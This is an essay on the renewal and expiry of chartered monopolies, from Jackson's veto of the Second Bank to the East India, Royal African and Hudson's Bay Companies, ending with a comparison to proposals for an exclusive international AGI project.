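Let *a* be the chance that Jackson would sign before the election, *b* the chance that he would sign after winning it, and *q* the chance that he would lose to someone willing to sign. If a veto ended all hope of a later deal with him, the Bank's chances of renewal were

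apply early: a + (1 − a)q

wait: q + (1 − q)b

and the gap between them is (1 − q)(a − b). Applying early is better whenever *a* is larger than *b*. With invented figures of 30 percent for *a*, 10 percent for *b* and 20 percent for *q*, an early application succeeds 44 percent of the time and a late one 28 percent. Swapping *a* and *b* swaps the results.

Clay's chance of winning the election affected how much the timing of the Bank's application mattered, but it did not favour either applying early or waiting. Clay could sign a bill in 1833 whether or not Jackson had vetoed one in 1832. Applying early therefore made sense as a bet on Clay only if the dispute itself would win him votes. Clay had an obvious reason to hope it would, but helping a candidate this way was dangerous for the Bank.

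Most historians describe the application as an attempt to damage Jackson in the election, but Jean Alexander Wilburn disagreed. According to Varsity Tutors' *Part 2 of Daniel Webster and the War on the Second Bank*, she argued that Biddle, Webster and most informed observers expected Jackson to win. If so, Biddle probably thought Jackson was more likely to sign before the election than after it. Jackson might sign while he still needed votes in Pennsylvania, the Bank's home state, but would have no reason to once he had won. McLane, who knew Jackson better, thought he was more likely to sign after the election.

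Whether the Bank lost its charter because Biddle applied early depends on how firmly Jackson had already decided against renewal. Hammond thinks that Jackson had not committed himself in his early years as president and that Biddle's direct action offended him. The National Endowment for the Humanities dates Jackson's final decision to Biddle's offer of 1829, and the evidence favours that date. Jackson kept a private list of objections, which he reworked for two years, under the same two headings: that the Bank was unconstitutional and that it endangered liberty. If he had already made up his mind, *a* and *b* were both close to zero, and applying early did little to reduce Biddle's chance of renewal. The Bank did lose the government's deposits, which Jackson might have left alone if it had stayed out of the election.

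Webster gave the Senate a different reason to decide quickly. He argued that if the charter was going to end, the Bank would need all four remaining years to call in its western loans and withdraw its notes without ruining its borrowers. This was a good argument for deciding early, but a decision in 1833 would still have left the Bank three years to do this.

The Senate passed the recharter bill on 11 June by 28 votes to 20, and the House followed on 3 July by 107 to 85. The bill would have extended the charter by fifteen years, with some changes meant to meet Jackson's objections. He vetoed it on 10 July. On 13 July the Senate voted 22 to 19 for the bill, six votes short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto. The June majority in the Senate was also less than two-thirds.

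### The arguments of the veto message

Jackson first objected that the Bank was a monopoly. It alone enjoyed the federal government's favour, he argued, and this raised the value of its shares far above what investors had paid. He complained that Congress was about to sell the same favour again without letting anyone else bid, even though a group of citizens outside the Bank had offered better terms for a charter of their own. The English Parliament had considered a similar rival bid for the East India trade in 1698. Jackson used the word "monopoly" loosely, because the Bank competed with hundreds of others for private customers, but no other bank could compete for the federal deposits.

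Jackson also feared how the Bank's managers could use their money, warning that they could "put forth their strength to influence elections" (quoted in Wells, *The Bank War*, 2023). Biddle soon gave this argument some support by having 30,000 copies of the veto message printed and distributed, because he thought it was so bad that it would hurt Jackson.

Foreigners held more than $8 million of the shares, and Jackson objected that their dividends drained money out of the country. The usual reply is that a country short of capital gains by letting foreigners invest without giving them control. Jackson's critics underrated his answer, which was that because foreigners could not vote, every share sold abroad left the choice of directors to a smaller group of Americans. On his figures, about $20 million of the $28 million in private stock still carried votes, so a majority of the voting stock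 was about $10 million instead of $14 million. But the charter of 1816 gave large shareholders fewer votes per share and capped each shareholder at thirty votes, which made it much harder for a few rich men to take control.

Jackson denied that precedent had settled whether the bank was constitutional. Congress had approved a national bank in 1791 and 1816 but had rejected one in 1811 and 1815. He also denied that the Supreme Court's ruling bound a president deciding whether to sign a bill. He pointed out that the Court had left Congress to judge how far a particular bank was necessary, so he could fairly ask whether this one needed all its privileges.

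Webster, in *Speech on the Presidential Veto of the Bank Bill*, replied that a president who could overrule the Court might enforce some laws and ignore others as he pleased, a power he called "purely despotic". But Webster also accepted that a president must consider whether a new bill is constitutional before signing it, and Jackson had done only that. Jackson was not refusing to obey the existing charter, which remained in force. Webster objected to where the message's reasoning might lead. Clay, in *Henry Clay's Speech on Jackson's Bank Veto*, argued that the framers of the Constitution could not have meant the veto for a question that Congress, the states and the public had examined so often, but the Constitution puts no such limit on the veto.

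The message ended with its best-known argument, that government should not add "artificial distinctions" to the natural inequalities between people. Jackson accepted that talent and hard work would make some men richer than others. He objected when the law granted exclusive privileges "to make the rich richer and the potent more powerful", because farmers and labourers could not obtain such favours for themselves. This argument applied equally to any charter granted by a special act of a legislature, including those of the state banks. Jackson soon gave several of these banks the federal deposits.

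### Was the privilege worth $17 million?

Jackson put a price on the Bank's privilege, as Sir George Savile had done for the Bank of England in 1781. He assumed that with a new charter the $28 million of private stock would sell for 50 percent above its face value, or $42 million. Buyers would pay this even though the Bank would owe the government a bonus of $3 million, so he added the bonus to the premium:

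$42 million − $28 million + $3 million = $17 million

Congress proposed to sell this for $3 million, in fifteen annual payments of $200,000. Because the payments were spread over fifteen years, they were worth less than that. At 6 percent, the most the charter let the Bank charge on its loans, their value at the start of the new term in 1836 was

$200,000 × [1 − 1.06^−15] / 0.06 ≈ $1.94 million

or about $1.54 million in 1832. Jackson had counted the bonus at its full $3 million on both sides of the comparison. Corrected, his figures make the privilege worth about $15.9 million in 1836 and the price about 12 percent of that, an even worse bargain than he claimed.

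His calculation left out the government's own shares. A 50 percent premium on that $7 million of stock would have been worth $3.5 million to the public. With the bonus, the public would have received about $5.4 million of a total gain of $19.4 million, or 28 percent. The bonus was also higher than in 1816, when it came to about $110,000 a year.

A stronger reply from the Bank's defenders was that a high share price reflects good management as well as privilege. Biddle had held down dividends and built up reserves, so each $100 share represented more than $100 of property. The government's sale of its own shares gives a rough idea of how much this mattered. Hammond reports that under an 1837 settlement, made after the federal charter had expired, the Bank paid $7.9 million for shares with a face value of $7 million, a premium of about 13 percent. If shareholders would have had that premium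 without any federal privilege, it accounts for $3.6 million of Jackson's $14 million and leaves $10.4 million. The sale is an imperfect guide because the two sides negotiated the price and the Bank later turned out to be weaker than it looked.

In the same message, Jackson gave a second, smaller figure that better measures the value of renewal. He wrote that everyone expected the bill to raise the share price by 20 or 30 percent, a gift to shareholders of at least $7 million after they had paid the bonus. Good management could not explain a jump on the day the bill passed, since the same people would run the bank before and after. But the earlier price already included some hope of renewal, so the jump would understate its value. If investors had thought renewal as likely as not, a $7 million jump would mean that renewal was worth $14 million to them.

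All these percentages were Jackson's guesses about what investors would pay. Still, even his lower figure is more than four times the value of the bonus in 1832, so his complaint about the price is well supported. But that complaint fits badly with his other objections. If Congress had no power to grant the privilege, a higher price would not have made the sale lawful, and Jackson's opponents could never have satisfied him by offering more.

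### Deposits, credit and the failure of 1841

Jackson beat Clay easily in November 1832 and then set out to weaken the Bank before its charter ended. Only the Treasury secretary could move the government's deposits, and Jackson had to replace two secretaries before he found one, Roger Taney, who would do it. The House had already resolved that the money was safe in the Bank. From the autumn of 1833 the Treasury placed new revenue in selected state banks, which opponents called "pet" banks, and spent down its remaining deposits in the Bank. The Bank stopped receiving the flow of state bank notes that had let it restrain other lenders.

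Biddle cut the Bank's loans, and a recession followed in the winter of 1833 to 1834. The National Endowment for the Humanities describes the cuts as retaliation intended to force Congress to renew the charter. Hammond sees some resentment in them, but points out that a bank due to close has to call in its loans, and that this one had just lost its largest depositor. Both motives probably played a part. Webster had warned in 1832 that an orderly closure would take years, but the Bank still had over two years of its term left and two more to wind up its affairs, so it did not need to cut lending so abruptly. The contraction hurt Biddle politically because it showed merchants the power Jackson had warned them about.

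*Speeches and Forensic Arguments* records that Webster asked the Senate in March 1834 for permission to introduce a bill that would continue the Bank for only six years. The attempt failed. Pennsylvania gave the Bank a state charter in February 1836, two weeks before the federal one expired.

Hammond calls the terms of this charter "extortionate" and reports that within five years they had made the Bank divert more than a third of its capital to the state's purposes. The Bank had $28 million in private capital, so it diverted more than $9 million. In 1832 Congress had asked for $3 million over fifteen years. The two sums are not strictly comparable, because some of the diverted money went into investments that might have paid a return. But the Bank accepted much worse terms for a much narrower privilege because by 1836 its only alternative was to close.

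Biddle then changed the Bank's business. It lent heavily against company shares, often to its own directors and officers, and by 1840 it owned shares in more than twenty other banks as well as in railways, canals and toll bridges. During the financial panic of 1837, it also bought cotton for export to hold up prices. The Bank could not turn any of these assets into cash quickly. Biddle retired in March 1839, apparently in triumph. That autumn the Bank stopped redeeming its notes, and in 1841 trustees took over its property to pay its creditors.

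The creditors eventually received everything they were owed, with interest, but the private shareholders received nothing. The government did much better because it had sold its shares in time and collected more than $7 million in dividends over twenty years. Hammond cites two estimates of its overall gain, $6 million and $8 million. The higher figure is the dividends plus the premium on the sale, so it seems to leave out the interest on the bonds the government had used to buy the shares. At 5 percent, those bonds cost $350,000 a year while they remained unpaid, which over twenty years would have cancelled out almost all the dividends.

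The Bank's failure is weak evidence that it had always been unsound, though Jackson's supporters took it as proof. Most of the bad investments came after 1835, and a bank with a federal charter and the government's business would have had less reason to make them. The failure is better evidence of how Biddle governed the Bank. For years, his directors had approved whatever he proposed while knowing little about it.

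### Why historians disagree about the Bank War

Historians of the "Bank War" try to explain why the Bank lost its charter and, separately, how the loss affected the economy.

Arthur Schlesinger's *The Age of Jackson* (1945) presents the veto as part of a wider struggle by working people and farmers to limit the power of business. Many of Jackson's followers did want "hard money", a currency of gold and silver only, because employers and merchants often paid them in notes that lost their value. Hammond accepts that Jackson had such followers but thinks they were too weak to win alone. He gives the decisive role to a new generation of businessmen and state bankers who wanted to lend freely and resented the Bank's restraint. The number of state banks had grown from 31 in 1801 to 329 in 1829, so they had much more influence than in the fight against the First Bank. Robert Remini's *Andrew Jackson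 and the Bank War* (1967) focuses on Jackson himself, attributing the veto to his belief that the Bank was a rival political power and arguing that his fight against it strengthened the presidency.

The votes in Congress are evidence against Hammond's argument. If state bankers had been powerful enough to destroy the Bank, they should have been able to defeat the bill in Congress, where members depended on local support, but it passed both houses. Wilburn also found that many state banks outside New York had supported renewal. Hammond's figure of 788 banks by 1837 is weak evidence for his argument, because most of the growth in the number of banks came after the veto and was partly a result of it.

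New York may have been different. Rousseau (2021) used private letters and official documents to trace how the Bank's opponents recruited allies and made backup plans, and concluded that chartered banks in New York City helped to destroy it. This supports a narrower version of Hammond's argument, in which a few bankers in one city helped Jackson once he had decided to act. New York was also connected to the veto's origins through James Hamilton, a son of the First Bank's founder, who helped to write Jackson's first attack on the Bank in 1829. Hamilton speculated in New York land and was the sort of man Hammond had in mind.

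Remini has the best explanation of the veto. Jackson's private notes contain the same objections as the veto message, and he wrote them long before Congress considered the bill. The election is weaker evidence for any of the three accounts. Jackson won comfortably, but his share of the popular vote was slightly lower than in 1828, so he probably won in spite of the veto or regardless of it. Schlesinger describes the beliefs of Jackson's followers well, but his account does not easily explain why a president who wanted to reduce paper money would then move the federal deposits to state banks that issued it.

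The economic dispute turns on why prices and lending rose so fast between 1834 and 1836, just before the crash of 1837. The traditional view, which Hammond and even Schlesinger shared, was that Jackson had removed the brake on state banks. Peter Temin challenged it in *The Jacksonian Economy* (1969). His method starts from the amount of coin in the country. If *S* is the total stock of coin, *c* the share of its money that the public holds as coin, and *r* the coin that banks keep for each dollar of notes and deposits, then the total stock of money is

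M = S / [c + r(1 − c)]

In the traditional account, the reserve ratio, *r*, should have fallen because banks no longer had to keep coin ready for the Bank's demands. If the public held 5 percent of its money in coin and banks cut their reserves from 20 percent to 10 percent, the money stock would rise by about two-thirds without any new coin. Temin found that the reserve ratio was about the same in 1836 as in 1832, while the stock of coin had more than doubled. Silver was arriving from Mexico, less was leaving for China, and British investors were lending heavily to Americans. On this evidence, the boom would have happened with or without the Bank.

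Temin's result is strong evidence against one version of the traditional account, that banks became reckless with their reserves, but it does not rule out every effect of the Bank's removal. Knodell's *Rethinking the Jacksonian Economy* (2006) examined the balance sheets of state banks for 1830 to 1836 and found that removing the Second Bank magnified the boom in commercial banking. She stresses that these banks worked like investment clubs. People often founded a bank to borrow from it, so a new charter created new lending even if the bank kept a normal reserve. When the Second Bank's branches closed, state-chartered banks replaced them as lenders.

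Both findings can be true, because if more banks open and each holds the same proportion of coin as before, the banking system grows but Temin's ratio does not change. Separating the findings further would require evidence on how much of the new lending replaced loans that the Second Bank had called in, and how much was additional. Silver from abroad probably set the size of the boom in money, while the Bank's removal changed who did the lending and made bank credit grow faster than it otherwise would have.

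Rousseau blames the way Jackson dismantled the Bank for a general financial failure and a recession, but thinks that in the long run the dismantling probably spread banking services more widely and put capital to better use. Jackson would not have welcomed this result, since by the end of his presidency he opposed every bank that issued paper money.

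## What decided renewal or expiry across the cases

The Second Bank of the United States lost its charter although both houses of Congress had voted to renew it, while the Bank of England continued after 1855 without a vote. The table below compares twelve decisions by the conditions each charter holder faced. It omits most routine wartime renewals in London.

| Decision | Government short of money | Excluded rivals | Holder's support in the legislature | Services hard to replace | Who had to act | Timing | Outcome |
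|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company, 1698 | Yes | Strong | Minority | Medium | Opponents | No fixed date | Rival took the privilege |
| East India Company, 1730 | No | Strong | Majority | Medium | Opponents | 3 years early | Renewed |
| East India Company, 1793 | Yes | Medium | Majority | High | Opponents | 2 years late | Renewed with a small concession |
| East India Company, 1813 | Yes | Strong | Minority | High for ruling India, low for trade | Supporters | Under a year early | India trade opened, China trade kept |
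| East India Company, 1833 | No | Strong | Minority | High for ruling India, low for trade | Supporters, after notice in 1831 | Under a year early | All trade lost, rule of India kept |
| Dutch East India Company, 1622 | Yes | Weak | Majority | High | Supporters | Under a year early | Renewed |
| Dutch East India Company, 1647 | Yes | Medium | Majority | High | Supporters | 3½ years late | Renewed |
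| Bank of England, 1781 | Yes | Weak | Majority | Medium | Opponents | 5 years early | Renewed |
| Bank of England, 1833 | No | Medium | Majority | High | Opponents | On time | Narrowed |
| Bank of England, 1844 | No | Weak | Majority | High | Opponents | 1 or 11 years early | Renewed, Bank divided in two |
| First Bank of the United States, 1811 | No | Medium | Even | Medium | Supporters | Weeks before expiry | Lapsed |
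| Second Bank of the United States, 1832 | No | Medium | Majority, but under two-thirds | Medium | Supporters | Nearly 4 years early | Vetoed, then lapsed |

A government counts as short of money if it was fighting a war, expected one soon or was still paying for the last one, whether or not the charter holder had anything to lend. Rivals count as strong if they had raised large sums or campaigned across many towns, medium if they lobbied but were divided or wanted only a share, and weak if nobody had organised. Support is judged by recorded votes where there were any, and otherwise by whether ministers or the leading Dutch provinces backed the charter holder.

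Services are rated high if nobody else could have taken them over within a year or two. The side that "had to act" is the one that would have lost if nobody had done anything more. Timing is measured from the earliest date the privilege could end.

Two of these columns can mislead. The majority column mostly restates the outcome, because a holder with a majority usually wins. It is informative only for the Second Bank, which had a majority and still lost. The ratings for services rely on hindsight, and it is easy to assume that no one else could have done a job just because the holder kept it.

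### Four explanations

Governments short of money renewed the privilege more or less intact in four of six cases, and other governments did so in two of six. Fiscal need best explains the Bank of England's renewal of 1781, which Lord North sold early to pay the navy's debts. It is weakest at explaining the Bank's peacetime renewal of 1833, as Broz and Grossman found with their statistical model.

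A government's need for money predicts when it opened talks better than it predicts whom it chose. In 1698 the government was short of money, and the East India Company lost its privilege because a rival group could lend more. In 1813 the government was at war again, but by then the Company was asking for help with its own debts.

The strength of organised rivals is a better predictor of the outcome. Where rivals were strong, the holder lost something in three cases out of four, and where they were weak, it always kept its privilege. The best example is again 1698, since without the syndicate's £2 million the Company would have had no competitor for its charter. The clearest exception is 1730, when merchants from three ports lost despite offering to refinance the government's debt to the Company. The government was at peace and did not urgently need to replace an old loan, and the prime minister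 supported the Company.

Weak opposition may make renewal more likely, but a secure monopoly could also cause weak opposition, because merchants have little reason to pay for a campaign against a holder they think is safe.

Some of the difference between these two explanations comes from who usually started new legislation. The historian Keirn, who studied the pamphlets and debates about the African trade in the 1690s and 1700s, found that private interest groups began most economic policy in Parliament, with little coordination by the government. Revenue was the notable exception. This pattern suggests that ministers would start the renewals that brought in loans, and outsiders would start the campaigns for open trade. Pitt's proposal to the Bank in 1800 and the merchants' petition of 1730 fit this pattern. The opening of the India trade fits less well, because Robert Dundas made it a condition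 of renewal in 1808, before the provincial towns had organised.

Changed ideas explain the end of the China monopoly in 1833 better than they explain any other case. Ministers still needed the tea duty, but because of new evidence as well as a new doctrine, they no longer thought that collecting it required a monopoly. Changed ideas explain the fate of the First Bank of the United States least well, because opinion among Republican leaders, including James Madison, had moved in the bank's favour by the time its bid for renewal failed.

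The First Bank is also the strongest example of political accident, since a single vote decided the result in each chamber. The murder of Spencer Perceval in 1812, which Bogart proposes as an accident affecting the India trade, is the weakest example, since ministers had already decided to open that trade. Accidents did more damage under the American rule of automatic expiry, because supporters who lost a vote in February 1811 had only two weeks left to try again. Jackson's veto also depended on who was president, but "accident" describes it poorly because voters had elected him and he had held his objections for years.

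### Services and the cost of doing nothing

The services column has the most regular pattern. In all seven rows rated high, the holder kept the work that was hard to replace, whether that was fighting in Asia, governing India or supplying the currency. It did not always keep the rest. The East India Company, for example, lost its trade but went on governing India. A service protected the part of the privilege it depended on, and ministers could end the other part if they could separate it from the first.

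Who had to act also mattered, though less consistently. When opponents had to act, the holder kept its privilege largely intact in four cases out of six and lost it altogether in one. When supporters had to act, the holder did so twice, both times in Dutch cases, and lost the privilege altogether three times. The Dutch company's charter ran out in 1643, but the company carried on for more than three years, so an expiry date had little effect when nobody was ready to act on it.

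Governments sometimes chose the default rule themselves. Ministers gave the East India Company notice in 1831, which meant that its China monopoly would end unless Parliament passed a new act. That decision was an early sign that the Company was losing, so the default rule does not fully explain the result.

### Open access and changing coalitions

Two broader theories try to explain why governments create such privileges and later give them up. The economists Douglass North and John Wallis and the political scientist Barry Weingast set out the more ambitious one in 2009. As Bogart summarises it, most societies in history have been "limited-access orders". In these, the ruling coalition restricts who may enter valuable markets and politics, and the profits give powerful groups a reason to support the regime instead of fighting it. In an "open-access order", anyone may set up a business or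 a political party, and competition keeps the peace.

According to the theory, a society must meet three conditions before it can open up. The law must apply equally to everyone within the elite, so that those who lose power in a change of government keep their property. Organisations must be able to exist without the rulers' permission. And political leaders must control the armed forces.

This implies that renewals go through three stages. At first, each new ruling group renegotiates the charter. Later, governments keep to the agreed dates. Finally, charters stop mattering because anyone can form a company under a general law. Bogart places the East India Company in the second stage after 1744, and its renewal dates broadly support him. The Bank of England fits less neatly, because Parliament weakened its monopoly mid-term in 1826.

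The military condition came last in India. The Company had an army of about 140,000 men when Parliament opened the India trade, and the Crown did not take over its forces until 1858. That army is hard to leave out, because it was one of the main reasons ministers hesitated to break the monopoly in 1793. A defender of the theory could reply that the condition concerns violence at home, where Parliament had controlled the army for more than a century.

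The economist Charles Calomiris and the political scientist Stephen Haber developed the other theory for banks, in *Fragile by Design* (2014). They treat banking rules as the result of a bargain between a government that needs finance and political support and bankers who want protection from competitors. The rules create protected profits, which the two share with whichever other groups the government needs to stay in power, at the expense of everyone else. Which groups a government needs depends on the country's political institutions, such as who can vote and how much power local governments have.

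On this view, a privilege lasts as long as the coalition behind it. Open competition may not follow when it ends, because a new coalition may give the benefits to someone else. Jackson, for example, attacked the Second Bank's exclusive privileges and then moved the federal deposits to selected state banks, which held special charters of their own. The states also had a financial interest in those banks, as Pennsylvania showed by the terms it extracted in 1836. The theory also extends to the Dutch East India Company, which won over excluded towns by giving them seats among its directors.

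Events after a privilege ended offer a fair test of the two accounts. The openings of 1813 and 1833 support North, Wallis and Weingast, since private British merchants of every kind could then enter the trade. The Second Bank's end at first supports Calomiris and Haber, but in 1838 New York let anyone who met fixed conditions open a bank without a special charter. American banking therefore passed from one privileged group to another and then, in at least one state, to something closer to open access.

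A shareholder could not have used either theory to predict the year the privilege would end. Both are also hard to prove wrong, because a historian can usually identify the winning coalition once the result is known. The coalition theory has particular trouble explaining why the same party, under the same constitution, let one national bank's charter expire in 1811 and created another bank in 1816. A war had changed what the government needed, so the explanation again depends on money and services.

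### Did growth open the trade?

Bogart's evidence suggests that much of the causation ran from British growth to the end of the monopolies, although he says that the question remains open. Economists usually expect open markets to cause growth. The cotton industry had grown enormously before 1813, and its owners then pressed for access to India. Total tax revenue had also risen, from about £18 million in 1790 to £67 million in 1810, which made the duties on Indian goods easier to give up.

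The India trade opened after that earlier growth, so the opening cannot have caused it. The opening may still have had an effect later, and growth would not necessarily have ended the monopoly by itself. War inflated the tax figures, and the tea trade stayed closed for another twenty years while the economy kept growing. Growth gave the monopoly richer opponents and the Treasury other sources of income, but ministers still had to decide to act.

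### What the famous cases leave out

Most of the companies in the table became famous by surviving for a long time or by ending in a public fight. This is a serious problem for any attempt to learn from them. Suppose that 28 companies each face a renewal every twenty years, and that each has an even chance of success every time. After four rounds, about two will be left:

28 × 0.5⁴ = 1.75

A historian who studied only those two would find eight renewals out of eight and conclude that governments almost never let a monopoly end, although the true rate would be one in two. The number 28 matches the count of early English trading companies that Bogart cites, but the even chance of renewal is invented.

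History Today's *Hudson's Bay Company* describes how the large joint-stock companies prospered between 1660 and 1688 while the older regulated companies, whose members traded separately under common rules, declined. The regulated companies are easy to overlook because a privilege that faded from disuse left no close vote or veto message to record in a table like the one above.

Dramatic endings also make conflict look more important than it was, because fewer books are written about a quiet lapse than about Jackson's war on the Second Bank. The twelve rows are not independent either, since five of them are about the East India Company. Broz and Grossman's method reduces part of the problem by also counting the years in which nothing happened, but it covers only one institution, which survived.

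Two companies outside the table provide a modest check. Historians have studied both, so they are not a random sample, but neither company's expired statute is well known.

### The Royal African Company

In 1672 Charles II granted the Royal African Company a monopoly of English trade with West Africa, including the trade in enslaved people. The charter let the Company seize the ships of interlopers and run its own courts, with no right of appeal. The monopoly lasted 26 years, although its term was a thousand years according to the University of Warwick's *How England’s political revolution empowered African leaders in the slave trade* (2025).

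Parliament opened the trade to Africa in 1698. *An Act to settle the Trade to Africa* (British History Online) allowed any English subject to trade there after paying a duty of 10 percent on exported goods. The Company received the money and had to spend it on its forts, which the act called "undoubtedly necessary". Private traders had the same right to protection in those forts as the Company. The act was to run for thirteen years, then to the end of the next session of Parliament, "and no longer".

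The Royal African Company's right to collect the duty expired in 1712, fourteen years after the Company lost its monopoly. William Pettigrew, in an extract printed in Schools History's *Lifting of the Royal African Company monopoly*, gives the Company's share of the trade as 86 percent in 1686 and 1 percent in 1730. The 1686 figure comes from a year when the monopoly was closest to being enforceable. *(Un)principled Agents* (Ruderman and van Waijenburg, 2023) gives database figures for the whole period from 1673 to 1698, when the Company made 423 of 718 English slaving voyages, or 59 percent. Measured from either starting figure, the Company had lost nearly all of its share by 1730.

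The East India Company is an unusually close comparison because Parliament extended its monopoly in 1712, the same year it let the African company's duty expire, and during the same war. The government's shortage of money cannot explain the difference, except that the African company was in no condition to lend. Pettigrew and Van Cleve, in *Parting Companies*, reject the common view that the courts had destroyed the African monopoly after 1688, since both companies could still sue interlopers for damages or make them post expensive bonds before sailing. They attribute the difference to what each company did for the state and to who opposed it. The East India Company had the beginnings of a territorial government in Asia and supplied military goods at home, while the African company offered nothing comparable. The African company's opponents also had allies among Caribbean planters, who wanted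 more enslaved workers at lower prices.

These private traders kept up the pressure for a long time. Pettigrew (2007) estimates in *Parliament and the Escalation of the British Slave Trade, 1690-1714* that Parliament spent about as much time on how to organise the slave trade as it later spent on abolishing it.

The case supports the view that organised rivals mattered, as did who had to act. It fits less well with the argument about services, because Parliament had called the forts necessary and then let the tax that paid for them end. A successor took over the forts only after the Company collapsed around 1750, and Parliament barred that successor from slave trading. The state could separate the service from the privilege, as it did in India, but here it took almost forty years.

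Bad management does not fully explain the Company's failure. Ruderman and van Waijenburg coded 292 letters of instruction that the Company gave its captains between 1685 and 1706. They found that it adapted quickly to competition, for instance by telling captains to watch its agents on the coast, who could now cheat it by dealing with more buyers. Its failure is only weak evidence against Lord Melville's later claim that an efficient company needs no monopoly, because after 1712 it still had to maintain forts and its competitors no longer had to contribute to their upkeep.

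The English slave trade grew after it was opened to more traders. The English sent 37 slaving voyages in 1686 and 120 in 1730, although rising demand from the colonies would have increased the number under any system. Open access meant that British traders enslaved and transported more people.

### The Hudson's Bay Company

Charles II chartered the Hudson's Bay Company in 1670, with exclusive rights to trade and settle in the lands that drain into the bay. In 1690 Parliament confirmed its privileges for seven years. Parliament did not replace that act when it expired, but the Company kept trading under its royal charter. The attorney general, answering a member in 1870, agreed that the seven years had long expired but said the charter was still valid, according to UK Parliament's record.

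He also accepted that an act of the 1690s had required the Company to pay the Crown £5 a share each year. The payments had stopped, and he did not know when or why. He said that if the Company had forfeited its rights by not paying, Parliament had repeatedly waived the forfeiture by recognising the Company in later laws.

After 1712 the Royal African Company and the Hudson's Bay Company were in much the same legal position. Each had a royal charter and an expired statute, and in the African case the expiry also removed the clause that had overridden the charter. The African company had almost no trade left within twenty years, while the Hudson's Bay Company kept its charter for more than a century and a half. The difference fits the argument about rivals. Merchants and planters petitioned Parliament against the African company year after year. The Hudson's Bay Company's main competitors for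 its first century were French, and they raided its trading posts instead of challenging its charter.

The Hudson's Bay Company later faced British rivals. According to the University of Oxford's *The Hudson's Bay Company* (2019), traders in Montreal had combined as the North West Company by 1779, and the competition turned violent after 1810. The two companies merged in 1821, as rival English and Dutch East India traders had done earlier. Parliament then extended the monopoly to the Northwest Territories and the land west of the Rocky Mountains under an exclusive fixed-term licence. The government renewed the licence in 1838 and let it expire in 1859. The Company kept its royal charter and continued to trade in the region without the licence.

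## Charter renewals as a precedent for an exclusive AGI project

The Hudson's Bay Company survived the expiry of an act of Parliament and a licence because it still held its royal charter of 1670. How hard a monopoly is to remove depends partly on whether its founders set an end date. Advocates of a single AGI project have differed on whether to set one, and one group did not.

### How each proposal would end

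Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a secure international laboratory that would be the only one permitted to develop advanced AI. Member states would outlaw all other training runs (the computation that produces an AI model) above a set size. They suggest a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. AI for narrow tasks such as reading medical images would stay open to everyone.

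The proposal for MAGIC sets no term, renewal date or procedure for closing it. Its staff would first build provably safe models that match existing ones before making them more capable. If they could not prove a model safe, they would stop and wait for new evidence, but MAGIC would keep its exclusive right. That right could even grow without a new decision by the member states, because the plan would lower the limit on everyone else as algorithms become more efficient. By contrast, Parliament had to pass a new act each time it strengthened the Bank of England's monopoly.

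*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) gives MAGIC an "exclusive mandate" and lets it build powerful systems once its researchers and world leaders have compelling evidence that this is safe. MAGIC's own staff would therefore help judge whether it had met the condition. The more recent *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

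The philosopher William MacAskill does include a deadline, in a draft treaty attached to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). His "Intelsat for AGI" is named after the body governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Nine democracies led by the United States would found the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. He wants it to have "at least a short-term monopoly", so that the developer could slow down or pause at dangerous moments. Members would need the project's approval to train their own models above 10^27 FLOP, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's.

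The treaty is interim, and its members must make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. MacAskill does not specify what happens if they miss the deadline. That was the most important rule for the chartered banks, since without a new act the Bank of England stayed open and the First Bank of the United States closed. He presents the note as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, so he may not have considered the question.

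MacAskill's clause follows Intelsat's history, as told in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes. To get other countries to sign quickly on terms that favoured it, the United States promised to renegotiate later. Talks opened in February 1969, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American share of votes at 40 percent and ended the American company COMSAT's management of the system.

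Intelsat provides better evidence than any chartered company does that a leading government will give up a dominant position when it has promised to. But its members needed more than two years to agree on a text and almost two more to bring it into force. At that pace, the process would take most of MacAskill's five years.

### Has any government granted an exclusive right?

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have given one project the exclusive right to build AGI. The nearest new venture is the European Future AI Initiative, announced on 2 December in Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, France and six other countries are backing a non-profit laboratory with resources worth more than €1 billion, and other states may join. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that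 the founders want to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. The laboratory would therefore add a developer to the field, and none of the three accounts mentions an exclusive right.

Governments have mostly discussed supervising several companies. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). A week later, the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a White House commitment, which Görgen (2026) criticises in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* as self-regulation with no public authority behind it. At a meeting in November, seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed independent assessments (Libnanews, 2026, *International security of the AI*).

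A merger of the leading laboratories is still only an idea. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly outlined it to staff as one of three outcomes, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. He reportedly prefers an international inspection body.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI argued for a field "in which many companies can succeed", with shared limits on how capable AI becomes. Constantin (2026) reported the proposal on 30 November in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company that might lose its business to an exclusive project has an interest in this position, but some outsiders also want many developers. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would delay superintelligence until 2040 and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders in the meantime.

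### Finke's case for a fixed period

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how an agreement to restrict AI should end. He assumes that China and the NATO countries have capped the computing power anyone may use to train a model. The cap would apply to every developer, so it would not create a monopoly. But one condition he considers for relaxing it is the creation of a single global project, with everyone else still under the cap. Relaxing the agreement this way would give that project an exclusive right to train models above the cap.

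His case for a fixed period is practical. Everyone can tell when a date has arrived, governments have signed such terms before, and a date can serve as a stopgap while experts work out something better. He rates a fixed period high on ease of verification and on precedent, but low on accuracy, by which he means whether the limits end when the danger has passed. A date arrives whether or not anyone has learned to make AI safe, and he ranks accuracy as the most important quality.

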